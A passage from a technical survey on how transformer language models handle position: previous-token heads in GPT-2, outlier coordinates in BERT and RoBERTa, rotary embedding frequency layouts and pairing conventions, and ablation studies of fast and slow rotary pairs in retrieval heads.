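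The result is surprising because GPT-2 has previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, and the averaged table has no information about the order of tokens within a group of ten. Yet three of the clearest such heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 (counting from 0), keep nearly the same attention patterns after the averaging.

The causal mask can provide positional information. Heads in the first layers attend roughly evenly to earlier tokens, and their output differs between positions even when the input rows are the same. Blocking every fifth token from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the layer 4 head, even with the original position matrix in place.

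The heads in layers 2 and 3 seem to find the previous token by elimination. Their scores rise with position, the mask removes everything after the current token, and a dip at the current token leaves the previous one with the highest score. These heads need precise position information, which they take from the hidden states. Averaging the position signal in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages that layer's head, but doing the same just before layer 4 has little effect on the head there, which mostly collects the earlier heads' results.

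GPT-2's previous-token heads therefore do not depend on the fine detail of the input helix, although they may depend on its coarse shape. The evidence comes from attention patterns and a few prompts, so it does not show whether the detail helps with other tasks. This result also limits what an analyst can infer from the input matrix, because a model can rebuild position information that the matrix lacks.

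### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

Some encoders have a few coordinates whose values are far larger in magnitude than the rest in almost every hidden state. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2021) examines more than 3.5 million token vectors each from BERT base and RoBERTa base, a retrained variant of BERT. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in all of them, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%.

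Luo and colleagues trace these values to the position embeddings and layer normalisation. In BERT, only the first position's vector has an extreme value at coordinate 557. Layer normalisation then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, both shared by all tokens. The gain at 557 is among the largest in most layers, and after the first normalisation the outlier appears in every token. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest entry in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards, and it has one of the largest biases.

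This connects the outliers to the position table but does not mean that they encode a token's position. A value that nearly every row shares cannot distinguish position 20 from position 200, and centring the matrix would remove it. Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict position and found that the outliers contributed more than other coordinates. But they measured contribution as weight size times value size, which favours large values. Their probe also had no constant term, so a nearly constant coordinate could have served as one.

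Their retraining experiment is stronger. They trained RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without position embeddings. The model with position embeddings developed an outlier at coordinate 81, and the model without them developed none. However, the model without them was also a very poor language model, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3, so it may have developed no outliers because it learned little overall.

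A single large coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, almost entirely because of the first coordinate, and it falls to 0 when that coordinate is set to zero. Luo and colleagues call setting a coordinate to zero in this way clipping. Before clipping, the average similarity between random words in RoBERTa was above 0.5 in every layer after the first. After clipping, the directions of the vectors were close to uniformly distributed in both models.

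Clipping also improved comparisons of meaning. On a sentence similarity benchmark, BERT's correlation with human ratings rose from 58.6 to 63.1 (100 is perfect) and RoBERTa's from 56.6 to 60.6. Accuracy at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose by about one point, though the layer and threshold were chosen on the same data. Classifiers trained on the clipped vectors performed about as well as before, presumably because they can learn to ignore a constant.

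Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, give a different account. They studied coordinates 308 and 381 in BERT base, and 77 and 588 in RoBERTa, the same pair that Luo and colleagues studied. The size of the hidden state at these coordinates correlated with the token's frequency in the training data far more strongly than at random coordinates. The trend remained when they excluded special tokens, which matters because CLS is both very frequent and always in first position.

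They also disabled the outliers inside the network by setting the layer normalisation weights and biases for those coordinates to zero in every layer. BERT's accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates made no difference. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that clipping was harmless, because they changed only the vectors they read out, not the network's computation. In BERT, removing the outliers also erased the pattern of most tokens attending to a few common ones, such as separators and punctuation.

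To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. Their results suggest that frequency matters, but not in a simple way. With ordinary text, removing the worst outlier cut accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. When they replaced many common words with rare ones, removing the worst outlier cut accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%, though they acknowledge that the altered text also made the model weaker. In the third model, separator tokens were about ten times rarer, but removing its outlier cut accuracy even more than with ordinary text, from 79.2% to 47.4%.

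The position account best explains how a large value gets into the same coordinate of every vector and inflates similarity scores. The frequency account explains why the value varies between tokens and why the network needs it. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms may play a role. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) extends the frequency account to later language models, linking outlier dimensions to the prediction of frequent tokens.

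Puccetti and colleagues found two outliers in the Vision Transformer, and disabling both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Word frequency cannot be the cause of these outliers, because image patches have no vocabulary. The model does have learned position vectors, which is consistent with position being the cause but does not confirm it.

An analyst can separate the effects of position and token frequency on a model's outlier coordinate by recording that coordinate for one token at many positions, and then for many tokens at one position. If the value hardly changes in either case, it is an offset and carries little information about position or frequency, even if it is large.

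## Working out which rotary dimensions turn fast and which turn slowly

Rotary encoding uses the same geometric series of speeds as the sinusoidal formula, but it has no table of position vectors to decompose. The speeds follow from a formula and a few settings in the model's configuration. How much an attention head relies on each speed depends on its trained weights, so measuring it requires running text through the model.

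### From a rotation to a score

A head with *d* coordinates in each query and key has *d*/2 frequency pairs, numbered from 0. At position *m*, the model turns pair *i* of the query and the key through an angle of $m\theta_i$ radians, where

$$\theta_i = \text{base}^{-2i/d}$$

The base is a constant, 10,000 in the original design. *AdaRoPE* (2026) writes the head's score as a sum with one term per pair of dimensions, divided by √*d*, so an analyst can study each pair's contribution separately.

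Take one pair with speed θ. Its query part is $q = (q_1, q_2)$ at position *m* and its key part is $k = (k_1, k_2)$ at position *n*. If *R*(φ) is the matrix that rotates by φ, the pair's share of the score is

$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

because transposing a rotation reverses it and successive rotations add their angles. The two positions now appear only as a difference. With *r* = *m* − *n*, the distance from the query back to the key, multiplying out gives the form that Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, use:

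$$s(r) = a\cos(\theta r) + b\sin(\theta r), \qquad a = q_1k_1 + q_2k_2, \quad b = q_1k_2 - q_2k_1$$

The rotation supplies the cosine and sine, while *a* and *b* come from the content of the two tokens, though they can also vary with absolute position if the hidden states hold it. If *q* = (2, 1) and *k* = (1, 2), then *a* = 4 and *b* = 3. In a pair that turns one radian per token, the share is then 4.0 at distance 0, 4.7 at distance 1, 1.1 at distance 2 and −3.5 at distance 3.

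Content can therefore move the distance at which a pair's share peaks, and the formula doesn't force distant tokens to score lower. In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) make this point against a common belief. If every entry of the query and key is 1, then *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 in every pair, and the total score is twice the sum of cosines that gave the dot product of two sinusoidal vectors. This score tends to fall with distance. If the entries are instead independent random normal numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance.

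### The layout of a 128-coordinate head

Wavelengths follow the sinusoidal formula with the model's own base in place of 10,000, so pair *i* repeats every $2\pi \cdot \text{base}^{2i/d}$ tokens. In a head with 128 coordinates reading 8,192 tokens, a base of 10,000 and a base of 500,000, which Llama 3 uses, produce quite different layouts:

| Pair | Wavelength, base 10,000 | Cycles in 8,192 tokens | Wavelength, base 500,000 | Cycles in 8,192 tokens |
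|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1,304 | 6.3 | 1,304 |
| 16 | 63 | 130 | 167 | 49 |
| 32 | 628 | 13 | 4,443 | 1.8 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 1.3 | about 118,000 | 0.07 |
| 63 | about 54,400 | 0.15 | about 2.56 million | 0.003 |

For a length of *L* tokens, the number of pairs that complete at least one cycle is

$$\left\lceil \frac{d}{2}\,\log_{\text{base}}\frac{L}{2\pi} \right\rceil$$

which gives 50 of the 64 pairs with base 10,000 and 35 with base 500,000. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, derived this count for LLaMA2, whose training texts were 4,096 tokens long. There, 46 pairs (92 coordinates) complete a cycle and the other 36 coordinates never do, so on longer texts those coordinates reach angles that the model never met in training.

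With base 10,000, the slowest pair turns about 0.95 radians over 8,192 tokens, and its cosine falls from 1 to 0.58, which is enough to separate near tokens from far ones. With base 500,000, the slowest pair turns only about 0.02 radians, and its cosine stays above 0.999. For the query and key above, its contribution rises only from 4.00 at distance 0 to 4.06 at the far end of the text, so the pair acts almost like an ordinary dot product.

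Even a slight sensitivity to position can matter. If the query and key parts were each ten times as long, the same rotation would change the score by about 6. After division by √128, this would multiply the farthest token's weight by about 1.7 relative to an identical token nearby. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that low sensitivity to position is not the same as carrying no position.

The length in the formula should be the greatest distance over which the layer can attend, which may be shorter than the text. In a layer that attends only to the last 1,024 tokens, 36 of the 64 pairs complete at least one cycle with base 10,000, however long the document is.

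### Which two coordinates form a pair

As with sinusoidal tables, implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) pairs adjacent coordinates, so pair 0 is coordinates 0 and 1. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the first half of the vector with the second, so pair 0 in a 128-coordinate head is coordinates 0 and 64.

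The forum user reminisce gave a small example in *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?* A quarter turn of every pair takes (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) to (−2, 1, −4, 3, −6, 5) if neighbouring dimensions are paired, and to (−4, −5, −6, 1, 2, 3) if each dimension in the first half is paired with its counterpart in the second. Hugging Face's Llama code uses the second pairing and is correct, because Hugging Face's conversion script reorders the rows of the query and key matrices to match, as the thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* shows. Reordering queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the second result is not the bug that reminisce suspected.

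Errors arise when weights and code follow different conventions. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed a conversion path that had skipped the reordering and left the model producing gibberish. A mismatch can also do subtler damage. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its demo code for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used the wrong layout in the indexer, the module that selects which earlier tokens the main attention reads. The indexer needs paired halves and the main attention needs adjacent pairs, so a single model can use both conventions.

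The wrong pairing convention can give plausible results, so an analyst may not notice the mistake. Suppose a head pairs halves, and its queries and keys are largest in the slow pairs 50 to 63, which occupy coordinates 50 to 63 and 114 to 127. Reading the vector as adjacent pairs would assign those values to pairs 25 to 31 and 57 to 63. The plot would show two tidy bands instead of one, and the first would seem to turn much faster than it does. Every *a* and *b* would also be wrong, because each would combine coordinates from two pairs that turn at different speeds.

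Rotating a vector with a single non-zero entry reveals the convention. This code runs the check on Hugging Face's Llama implementation and needs no trained weights:

```python
import torch
from transformers import LlamaConfig
from transformers.models.llama.modeling_llama import (
    LlamaRotaryEmbedding, apply_rotary_pos_emb)

rope = LlamaRotaryEmbedding(LlamaConfig())  # 128 coordinates per head
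x = torch.zeros(1, 1, 2, 128)     # batch, head, position, coordinate
x[..., 0] = 1
cos, sin = rope(x, torch.arange(2)[None])
y, _ = apply_rotary_pos_emb(x, x, cos, sin)
print(y[0, 0, 1].nonzero().flatten())       # 0 and 64
```

At position 1, coordinate 0 becomes cos 1 = 0.54 and its partner, coordinate 64, becomes sin 1 = 0.84. This code therefore pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. If it paired adjacent coordinates, the partner would be coordinate 1. Repeating the test for every coordinate gives its partner and speed, and shows which coordinates do not turn. The angle of a slow pair is easier to read at a position in the thousands. A further check is to add up every pair's contribution to the score for a few real queries and keys, and compare the total with the model's score before softmax.

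### Measuring how much a head uses a pair

Barbero and colleagues start from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths:

$$|s(r)| \le |q|\,|k|$$

Here |*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the query and key within one pair of dimensions. If either is near zero, the pair can hardly affect the score at any distance. Averaging the lengths over many tokens shows how large the head's queries and keys typically are at each rotation speed.

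Wu and colleagues propose the squared amplitude, *a*² + *b*², averaged over inputs and token pairs, as a more direct measure. It equals the product of the squared query and key lengths, |*q*|²|*k*|². In the example, the query and key each have length √5, so the product is 5 × 5 = 25, which matches 4² + 3². Averaging this product over token pairs can show whether long queries are paired with long keys, which separate averages of query length and key length cannot show.

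Many models normalise queries and keys just before the rotation, so lengths should be measured after normalisation. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so cached keys, which are usually stored already rotated, work equally well. But averaging rotated keys before taking the length would make fast pairs look short, because vectors that point in different directions cancel. Heads are best kept separate, since an average over a layer can hide a single head that depends on a fast pair.

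A rotary pair may have little effect even if its query and key parts are long. Their lengths limit how much the pair can contribute to an attention score, but its actual contribution can be near zero if the rotated query and key parts are close to perpendicular. If a slow pair has almost the same key part for every token, it adds almost the same amount to all of one query's scores, and softmax cancels any amount that the scores share. Other pairs may already give one token nearly all the attention weight, or later layers may not use the head's output.

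Freezing one pair's rotation is a stronger test. The analyst sets that pair's angle to zero at every position, leaves the others turning, and records the change in the attention pattern and in the model's prediction loss. The frozen pair contributes *a* at every distance, so it keeps its content term but no longer depends on distance. Deleting the pair, by setting both its coordinates to zero, also removes the content term. If deleting a pair does damage and freezing it does not, the head was using the pair for content.

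This test also has weaknesses. A fast pair's contribution normally averages out over distance, so freezing the pair introduces a constant term that was absent in training, which may cause some of the damage. Neighbouring pairs can also compensate for each other. In the 128-coordinate head with base 10,000, each wavelength is only 15% longer than the last, so freezing a block of adjacent pairs may reveal an effect that freezing a single pair misses.

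### A larger base, and speeds changed after training

Raising the base slows every pair except pair 0, and slows the last pairs most. In *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with bases of 10,000 and 500,000. The larger base raised the average on five short-text benchmarks from 41.1 to 42.7 at 650 million parameters and from 52.6 to 53.4 at 1.3 billion. On long-text tests, it helped the larger model (49.8 to 51.3) but not the smaller one (36.1 to 35.8).

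When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 at its original length of 4,096 tokens, both raising and lowering the base from 10,000 improved its performance on longer texts. They explain that a base of 500 makes every pair complete a cycle within 4,096 tokens, so later positions produce no new angles. A very large base makes the slow pairs turn so little that they stay within familiar angles for much longer.

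The speeds may depend on more than the base. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.rope* implements Llama 3.1's scaling method, which leaves fast pairs unchanged and divides the speed of slow ones by a fixed factor. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the settings to look up, including the base (`rope_theta`), the type of scaling (`rope_type`) and the share of coordinates that rotate (`partial_rotary_factor`). Within a model, these settings can differ between kinds of layer.

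### Rotating only some coordinates

Many designs leave some coordinates of each query and key unrotated so that the attention head can use them to compare content regardless of distance. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) found that rotating as few as 10% of the coordinates could match full rotation in final training loss, depending on the architecture and sequence length. Rotating none of them slowed training and could cause sudden spikes in the loss.

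The rotating coordinates can be anywhere in the vector. One function in NVIDIA's *rope utils* rotates the coordinates at the start and passes the rest through unchanged. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rotates the last 64 coordinates of each query and key.

DeepSeek-V4 also rotates its values, which rotary models usually leave unrotated, because its attention uses the same vector as both key and value. Without a correction, the rotated coordinates would carry absolute position into the head's output. The model therefore rotates the last 64 coordinates of the output backwards by the query's position. A value from position *n* has been rotated by *n*θ, and after the correction for a query at *m* its rotation is (*n* − *m*)θ, so what reaches the residual stream depends on distance. Anyone analyzing this model has to look for rotary position in the head's output as well as in its attention scores.

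Gemma 4, another open-weight family of 2026, uses different rotary settings in its local and global layers. The 31-billion-parameter version has 50 local layers, which reach back 1,024 tokens, and 10 global ones, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The global layers use p-RoPE, a variant proposed by Barbero and colleagues that leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. *Gemma 4* (jianyuh, 2026) describes rotating only the first 25% of pairs in these layers. A Hugging Face configuration file for a small model of this type sets the base to 1,000,000 in the global layers and 10,000 in the local layers.

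Rotating 25% of a head's coordinates can produce very different speeds depending on the implementation. The standard method in Hugging Face's *modeling_rope_utils.py* spreads the full range of speeds over the coordinates that rotate, while Gemma 4 computes speeds for the whole head and keeps only the fastest quarter. In a 128-coordinate head with a base of 1,000,000, both methods rotate 16 pairs, but the slowest pair has a wavelength of about 2.6 million tokens under the standard method and about 160 under Gemma 4's. A Gemma 4 global layer can attend across up to 256,000 tokens, but none of its rotating pairs has a wavelength above about 200 tokens.

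### Splitting pairs between axes

An image patch has a row and a column, and a video patch also has a time, so models for such data divide the frequency pairs between the axes. Each pair turns in proportion to the patch's position on its axis. Two patches in the same row therefore have a distance of zero in every row pair, however far apart they are in the flattened sequence. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that the split is often uneven. For example, 64 pairs cannot be divided equally among three axes.

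Pair number then doesn't reliably indicate speed, because one design might restart the series of speeds for each axis, while another might split a single series into sections and give one axis all the fast pairs. Distances are also much shorter. On a grid of 32 by 32 patches, the greatest distance along an axis is 31, so a pair with a wavelength of 628 turns only 0.31 radians across the image. The layout therefore needs a separate calculation for each axis, using that axis's length.

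Li and colleagues' design applies a fixed orthogonal matrix to each block of four coordinates, rotates the result, and then applies the inverse matrix, so each speed belongs to directions that mix all four coordinates instead of to a coordinate pair. The single-entry check reveals this mixing because four entries come out non-zero instead of two. Multiplying the queries and keys by the same orthogonal matrix first makes the pairwise analysis valid again.

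## What trained models do with fast and slow rotary dimensions

The rotary formula gives every head the same range of speeds, but trained models use them very unevenly. Barbero and colleagues ran ten Shakespeare quotations through Gemma 7B and averaged the lengths of the queries and keys in each of its 128 frequency pairs. In every layer, the slow pairs had much longer queries and keys than the others. The values, which Gemma doesn't rotate, had no such pattern, so the imbalance probably comes from the rotation. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar imbalance, starting at about pair 40 of 64, where a full turn takes roughly 23,000 tokens.

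Barbero and colleagues propose that a few heads use fast pairs to attend by position, while slow pairs match tokens by content. Later experiments support much of this proposal, but they also show that an analyst can't label a coordinate from its speed alone, because the right label also depends on the head and the length of the text.

### How a head attends by position

In Gemma's first layer, the key vectors of two of the 16 heads have unusually large norms in the fast pairs. Each token attends to itself in head 5 and to the previous token in head 8, regardless of what the words are. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of the fastest pairs was a consistent sign of heads that attend by position in this way.

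The mechanism is simple. Suppose every query and every key has the same part ψ in a pair with speed θ. At distance *r*, the pair contributes

$$|\psi|^2 \cos(\theta r)$$

to the score, which is highest when *r* = 0, so each token attends to itself. If the key part is turned one step ahead, the contribution becomes $|\psi|^2\cos(\theta(r-1))$, which is highest for the previous token. Fast pairs suit this purpose because their contribution falls steeply on either side of the target. At one radian per token, it drops to 54% of its peak after one token. At 0.0001 radians per token, the same drop takes 10,000 tokens.

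One fast pair is rarely enough to single out the target token. At one radian per token, a token 44 places from the target gets almost the same contribution as the target, because 44 radians is very close to seven full turns. Gemma's next pair turns about 0.93 radians per token, so at that distance it points almost the opposite way. Several fast pairs together therefore distinguish the target much more clearly than any one of them. The proof by Barbero and colleagues that rotary heads can attend this way avoids the problem by instead letting the length of ψ grow without limit.

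They also prove that a head without rotation cannot produce these patterns on its own. If a text contains the same token twice in a row, both copies enter the first layer with the same vector, so they have the same key. Softmax then gives them equal weights, so neither can receive more than half of the attention. The proof doesn't cover later layers, where the hidden states may already contain positional information because of the causal mask.

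Some heads combine both uses. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. Its keys are active in the fastest pairs, which can pick out the previous token, and in a band of slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues believe the slow band supports attention to the special token.

### Where matching by content breaks down

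To match by content, a head needs a score that depends on the two tokens and hardly at all on the distance between them. Slow pairs come close to this over short distances. But even in Gemma's slowest pair, the contribution of a perfectly aligned query and key falls to zero at a distance of about 14,600 tokens, and beyond that it becomes negative and lowers the score.

Barbero and colleagues prove this for a head with a single frequency pair. In a long enough text, the pair's rotation comes arbitrarily close to every angle. Some arrangement of the text therefore puts the target token at a distance where its contribution is negative and another token at a distance where its contribution is positive. The head then attends to the wrong token, so it cannot reliably attend to its target.

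The theorem applies to text of unlimited length, so it constrains a model less within its actual context. In Llama 3, which uses a base of 500,000, the slowest pair turns only about 0.3 radians over 128,000 tokens, so an aligned query and key keep 95% of their contribution. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger base helps with long texts. The proof also doesn't cover real heads, which have many pairs.

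Their p-RoPE variant, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated, removes the problem for those pairs. The number *p* is the share of pairs that still rotate. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on 8,192-token contexts and measured perplexity (lower is better) on two datasets:

| Rotation | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| All pairs, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
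| All pairs, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| All but the slowest 25% | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Only the fastest 25% | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| All but the fastest 25% | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the rotary dimensions unrotated improved perplexity by 0.5% on Wiki and by almost nothing on FlanV2. Differences this small could be chance variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that models of this size do not need the slowest quarter to rotate at this length.

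The last row does not fit neatly with a strict division of the pairs. Without the fastest quarter, no pair turns more than 0.1 radians per token, yet perplexity on Wiki was about the same as with full rotation. Gemma 7B uses its fastest pairs to attend by position, but a model trained without them can apparently do nearly as well by other means.

### What retrieval heads lose without their slow pairs

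Several researchers have removed pairs of dimensions to test which ones a model needs. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, argue that a head retrieving information from a long text cannot learn a query and key that reliably agree in a fast pair. The answer to a question may be anywhere in the text, so the pair may have turned through any angle between the two.

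In a controlled experiment, an attention head was trained to retrieve the right value from random subsets of key-value pairs. With rotation, the trained queries and keys had small entries in the fast coordinates, and removing those coordinates hardly affected the loss. Without rotation, training produced no such difference between coordinates.

They then gave three language models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They selected the heads in which the question and answer attended strongly to the documents, and zeroed some of the 128 coordinates in each. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, with the answer in the first, tenth or last document:

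| Coordinates zeroed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

For this task, these heads depend heavily on their slow coordinates and hardly at all on their fast ones. In Llama, the effect of removing the slow coordinates also depended on how far the answer was from the question. Zeroing the 16 slowest cut accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly when the answer was in the last document, next to the question. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% for all three answer positions, so the effect does not always depend on distance.

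In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated the test with better controls. The models had to find a random five-character passphrase in text from public-domain books. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase sentence often enough when the model was about to answer. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4% to 9% of heads qualified. Switching off all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

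To test the frequency pairs, Bayram zeroed coordinates in OLMo 2's 30 strongest retrieval heads and tested the model on 200 texts of 4,096 tokens each. Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates lowered accuracy to 88.5%. Accuracy stayed at 100% when he zeroed the 16 fastest coordinates, 16 random ones, or the 16 slowest in other heads of the same layers. Zeroing the 32 slowest lowered accuracy to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random ones lowered it only to 98%, so the larger drop was not simply the result of losing 32 coordinates.

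The frequency test covered OLMo 2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, but neither of the LLaMA models in the original survey. Altering half of each model's retrieval heads lowered accuracy in all five, by between 12.5 and 72 percentage points. In Mistral, the same change to the control heads also destroyed retrieval. When Bayram selected Mistral's heads with a stricter measure of copying, altering them reduced accuracy to zero, while altering the control heads had no effect. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and the task is artificial, but the direction of the effect agrees with Chiang and Yogatama's results on ordinary questions.

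Bayram infers that the slow pairs are important because they encode long-range position. The experiment cannot establish this, since zeroing a coordinate removes its content as well as its rotation, and the small rotation angles suggest that the content is what matters. In OLMo 2, the 16 slowest coordinates form eight pairs, none of which turns more than 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. For a given query and key, these pairs therefore contribute nearly the same amount to the attention score at every distance in the test, unless the query and key vectors have extremely large norms in those pairs. If all the keys were also alike in these pairs, the pairs would add nearly the same amount to every score, and softmax would cancel it. The retrieval heads must therefore be using differences between the keys themselves.

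These pairs may also have effects outside retrieval. Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.9% in OLMo 2 and by about 10% in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Switching off the rotation alone

Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, run both the deletion test and the freezing test on each frequency pair. After each change, they compare the head's new attention weights with the original weights *p*:

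$$D_{\text{delete}} = \frac{\mathrm{JS}(p,\,p_{\text{delete}})}{\ln 2}, \qquad D_{\text{freeze}} = \frac{\mathrm{JS}(p,\,p_{\text{freeze}})}{\ln 2}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Dividing by ln 2 puts both results on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 1, for weights that do not overlap. The first result measures how much the head depends on the pair, and the second measures how much it depends on the pair's rotation.

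In Qwen3-4B, heads that retrieve information depend mainly on the slowest pairs. Deleting one of these pairs can change the attention substantially, while freezing it usually has much less effect, as expected if these heads match by content. Other heads depend on the fast pairs and on a band of moderately slow ones. Freezing these pairs has a similar effect to deleting them, so the heads are using position. Many heads show both patterns. Shi and colleagues report the same division in other Qwen3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

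The band marks the boundary between the two uses, and its location depends on the length of the training texts. Shi and colleagues trained small models, with 380 million parameters and 32 pairs per head, to find it:

| Training length | Base | Pairs in the band | Wavelengths (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 21 and 22 | 2,650 and 3,533 |
| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 14 and 15 | 2,650 and 4,080 |
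| 4,096 | 10,000 | about 24 | about 6,283 |

Changing the base moved the band to different pair numbers, but its wavelengths stayed between 1.3 and 2 times the training length in all three models. A pair that is "slow" in one model may therefore be in the positional band of another.

Freezing pairs 21 and 22 in the first of these models after training lowered average retrieval accuracy from 27.7% to 21.6%, while accuracy on short commonsense questions stayed at about 42.6%. Accuracy fell most on the three tasks with the longest prompts, dropping from 17.6% to 2.2% on one of them. Freezing other neighbouring pairs caused no comparable drop on those tasks. So these slow pairs carry positional information that the model needs, although each takes more than 2,048 tokens to complete a turn.

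A model that depends on such pairs can also fail beyond its training length. A model trained on 2,048-token sequences with full rotation scored 0.2% on a test of finding one fact in 4,096 tokens, while one trained without rotation in pairs 21 to 31 scored 98.2%. Removing rotation only from pairs 23 to 31, which left the band rotating, gave 0.0%. The improvement was less complete on harder versions of the test, and the successful model still failed at some intermediate lengths, including about 3,000 tokens.

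These results bear on how to choose *p* in p-RoPE. The model that failed rotated 72% of its pairs, almost the same share as the best model of Barbero and colleagues. But that model rotated 75% of its pairs with a longest wavelength of at most about 6,000 tokens, which is shorter than the 8,192 tokens it trained on. The important choice is probably where the cutoff falls relative to the training length, which a percentage alone does not specify. Barbero and colleagues expected their variant to help on longer texts but did not test it beyond 8,192 tokens.

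Shi and colleagues also tested unrotated attention in a mixed design, where some heads attend across the whole text without rotation and others use a recurrent method suited to nearby tokens. Adding rotation to the whole-text heads lowered average retrieval accuracy from 29.0% to 23.7%, and lowered accuracy on a fact-finding test with texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens from 68.4% to 22.4%. Commonsense accuracy barely changed. In this design, then, unrotated coordinates let a head match content at longer distances than those in training, while other parts of the model supply local order.

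### The dispute over very large values

Slow pairs often contain a few very large values, and researchers disagree about their purpose. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measure the size of each query and key coordinate over a whole text and call it massive if it exceeds five times the head's average. They find that massive values concentrate in similar coordinates across heads in every rotary model they examined, but not in GPT-2, OPT or other models without rotation.

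They interpret these values as essential for contextual knowledge, meaning information in the prompt, as opposed to facts that the model learned in training. To test this, they replaced the largest query and key entries with an average while the model read the prompt. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
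| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a passkey, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2.0 | 100 → 9.0 | 100 → 9.0 |
| Recalling facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Tasks that depend on the prompt clearly suffered most. But guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would score about 50%, so scores between 2% and 11% suggest that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer. Llama 3's output on the reviews supports this, since its perplexity rose to about 80 and its text became highly repetitive. The intervention damaged the model's ability to respond to the prompt at all, so the IMDB result cannot show that the large values specifically hold knowledge about the review.

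The control is also weak. Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead of the largest, and accuracy hardly changed. Changing small entries probably alters the attention scores far less, so this result does not show that the large entries have a special role. A fairer control would make equally large changes elsewhere in the queries and keys.

Another of their experiments better supports a link with context. They told the models that geography had changed and that New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States. The intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50% on such questions. Disrupting the models' largest values raised their scores well above that, apparently because the false statement no longer affected their answers. This fits the claim that the large values help a model use its prompt, though it does not show how.

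Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, gives an explanation based on attention patterns. It starts from the average query and average key in a pair. If φ is the angle from the query to the key, measured anticlockwise, their contribution at distance *r* is

$$d(r) = |\bar q|\,|\bar k|\cos(\phi - \theta r)$$

Jonasson calls a pair an offset feature if this contribution never returns to its starting value within the context length *L*. The pair must then complete less than one turn over *L*, and the angle must satisfy

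$$\phi > \pi + \frac{L\theta}{2}$$

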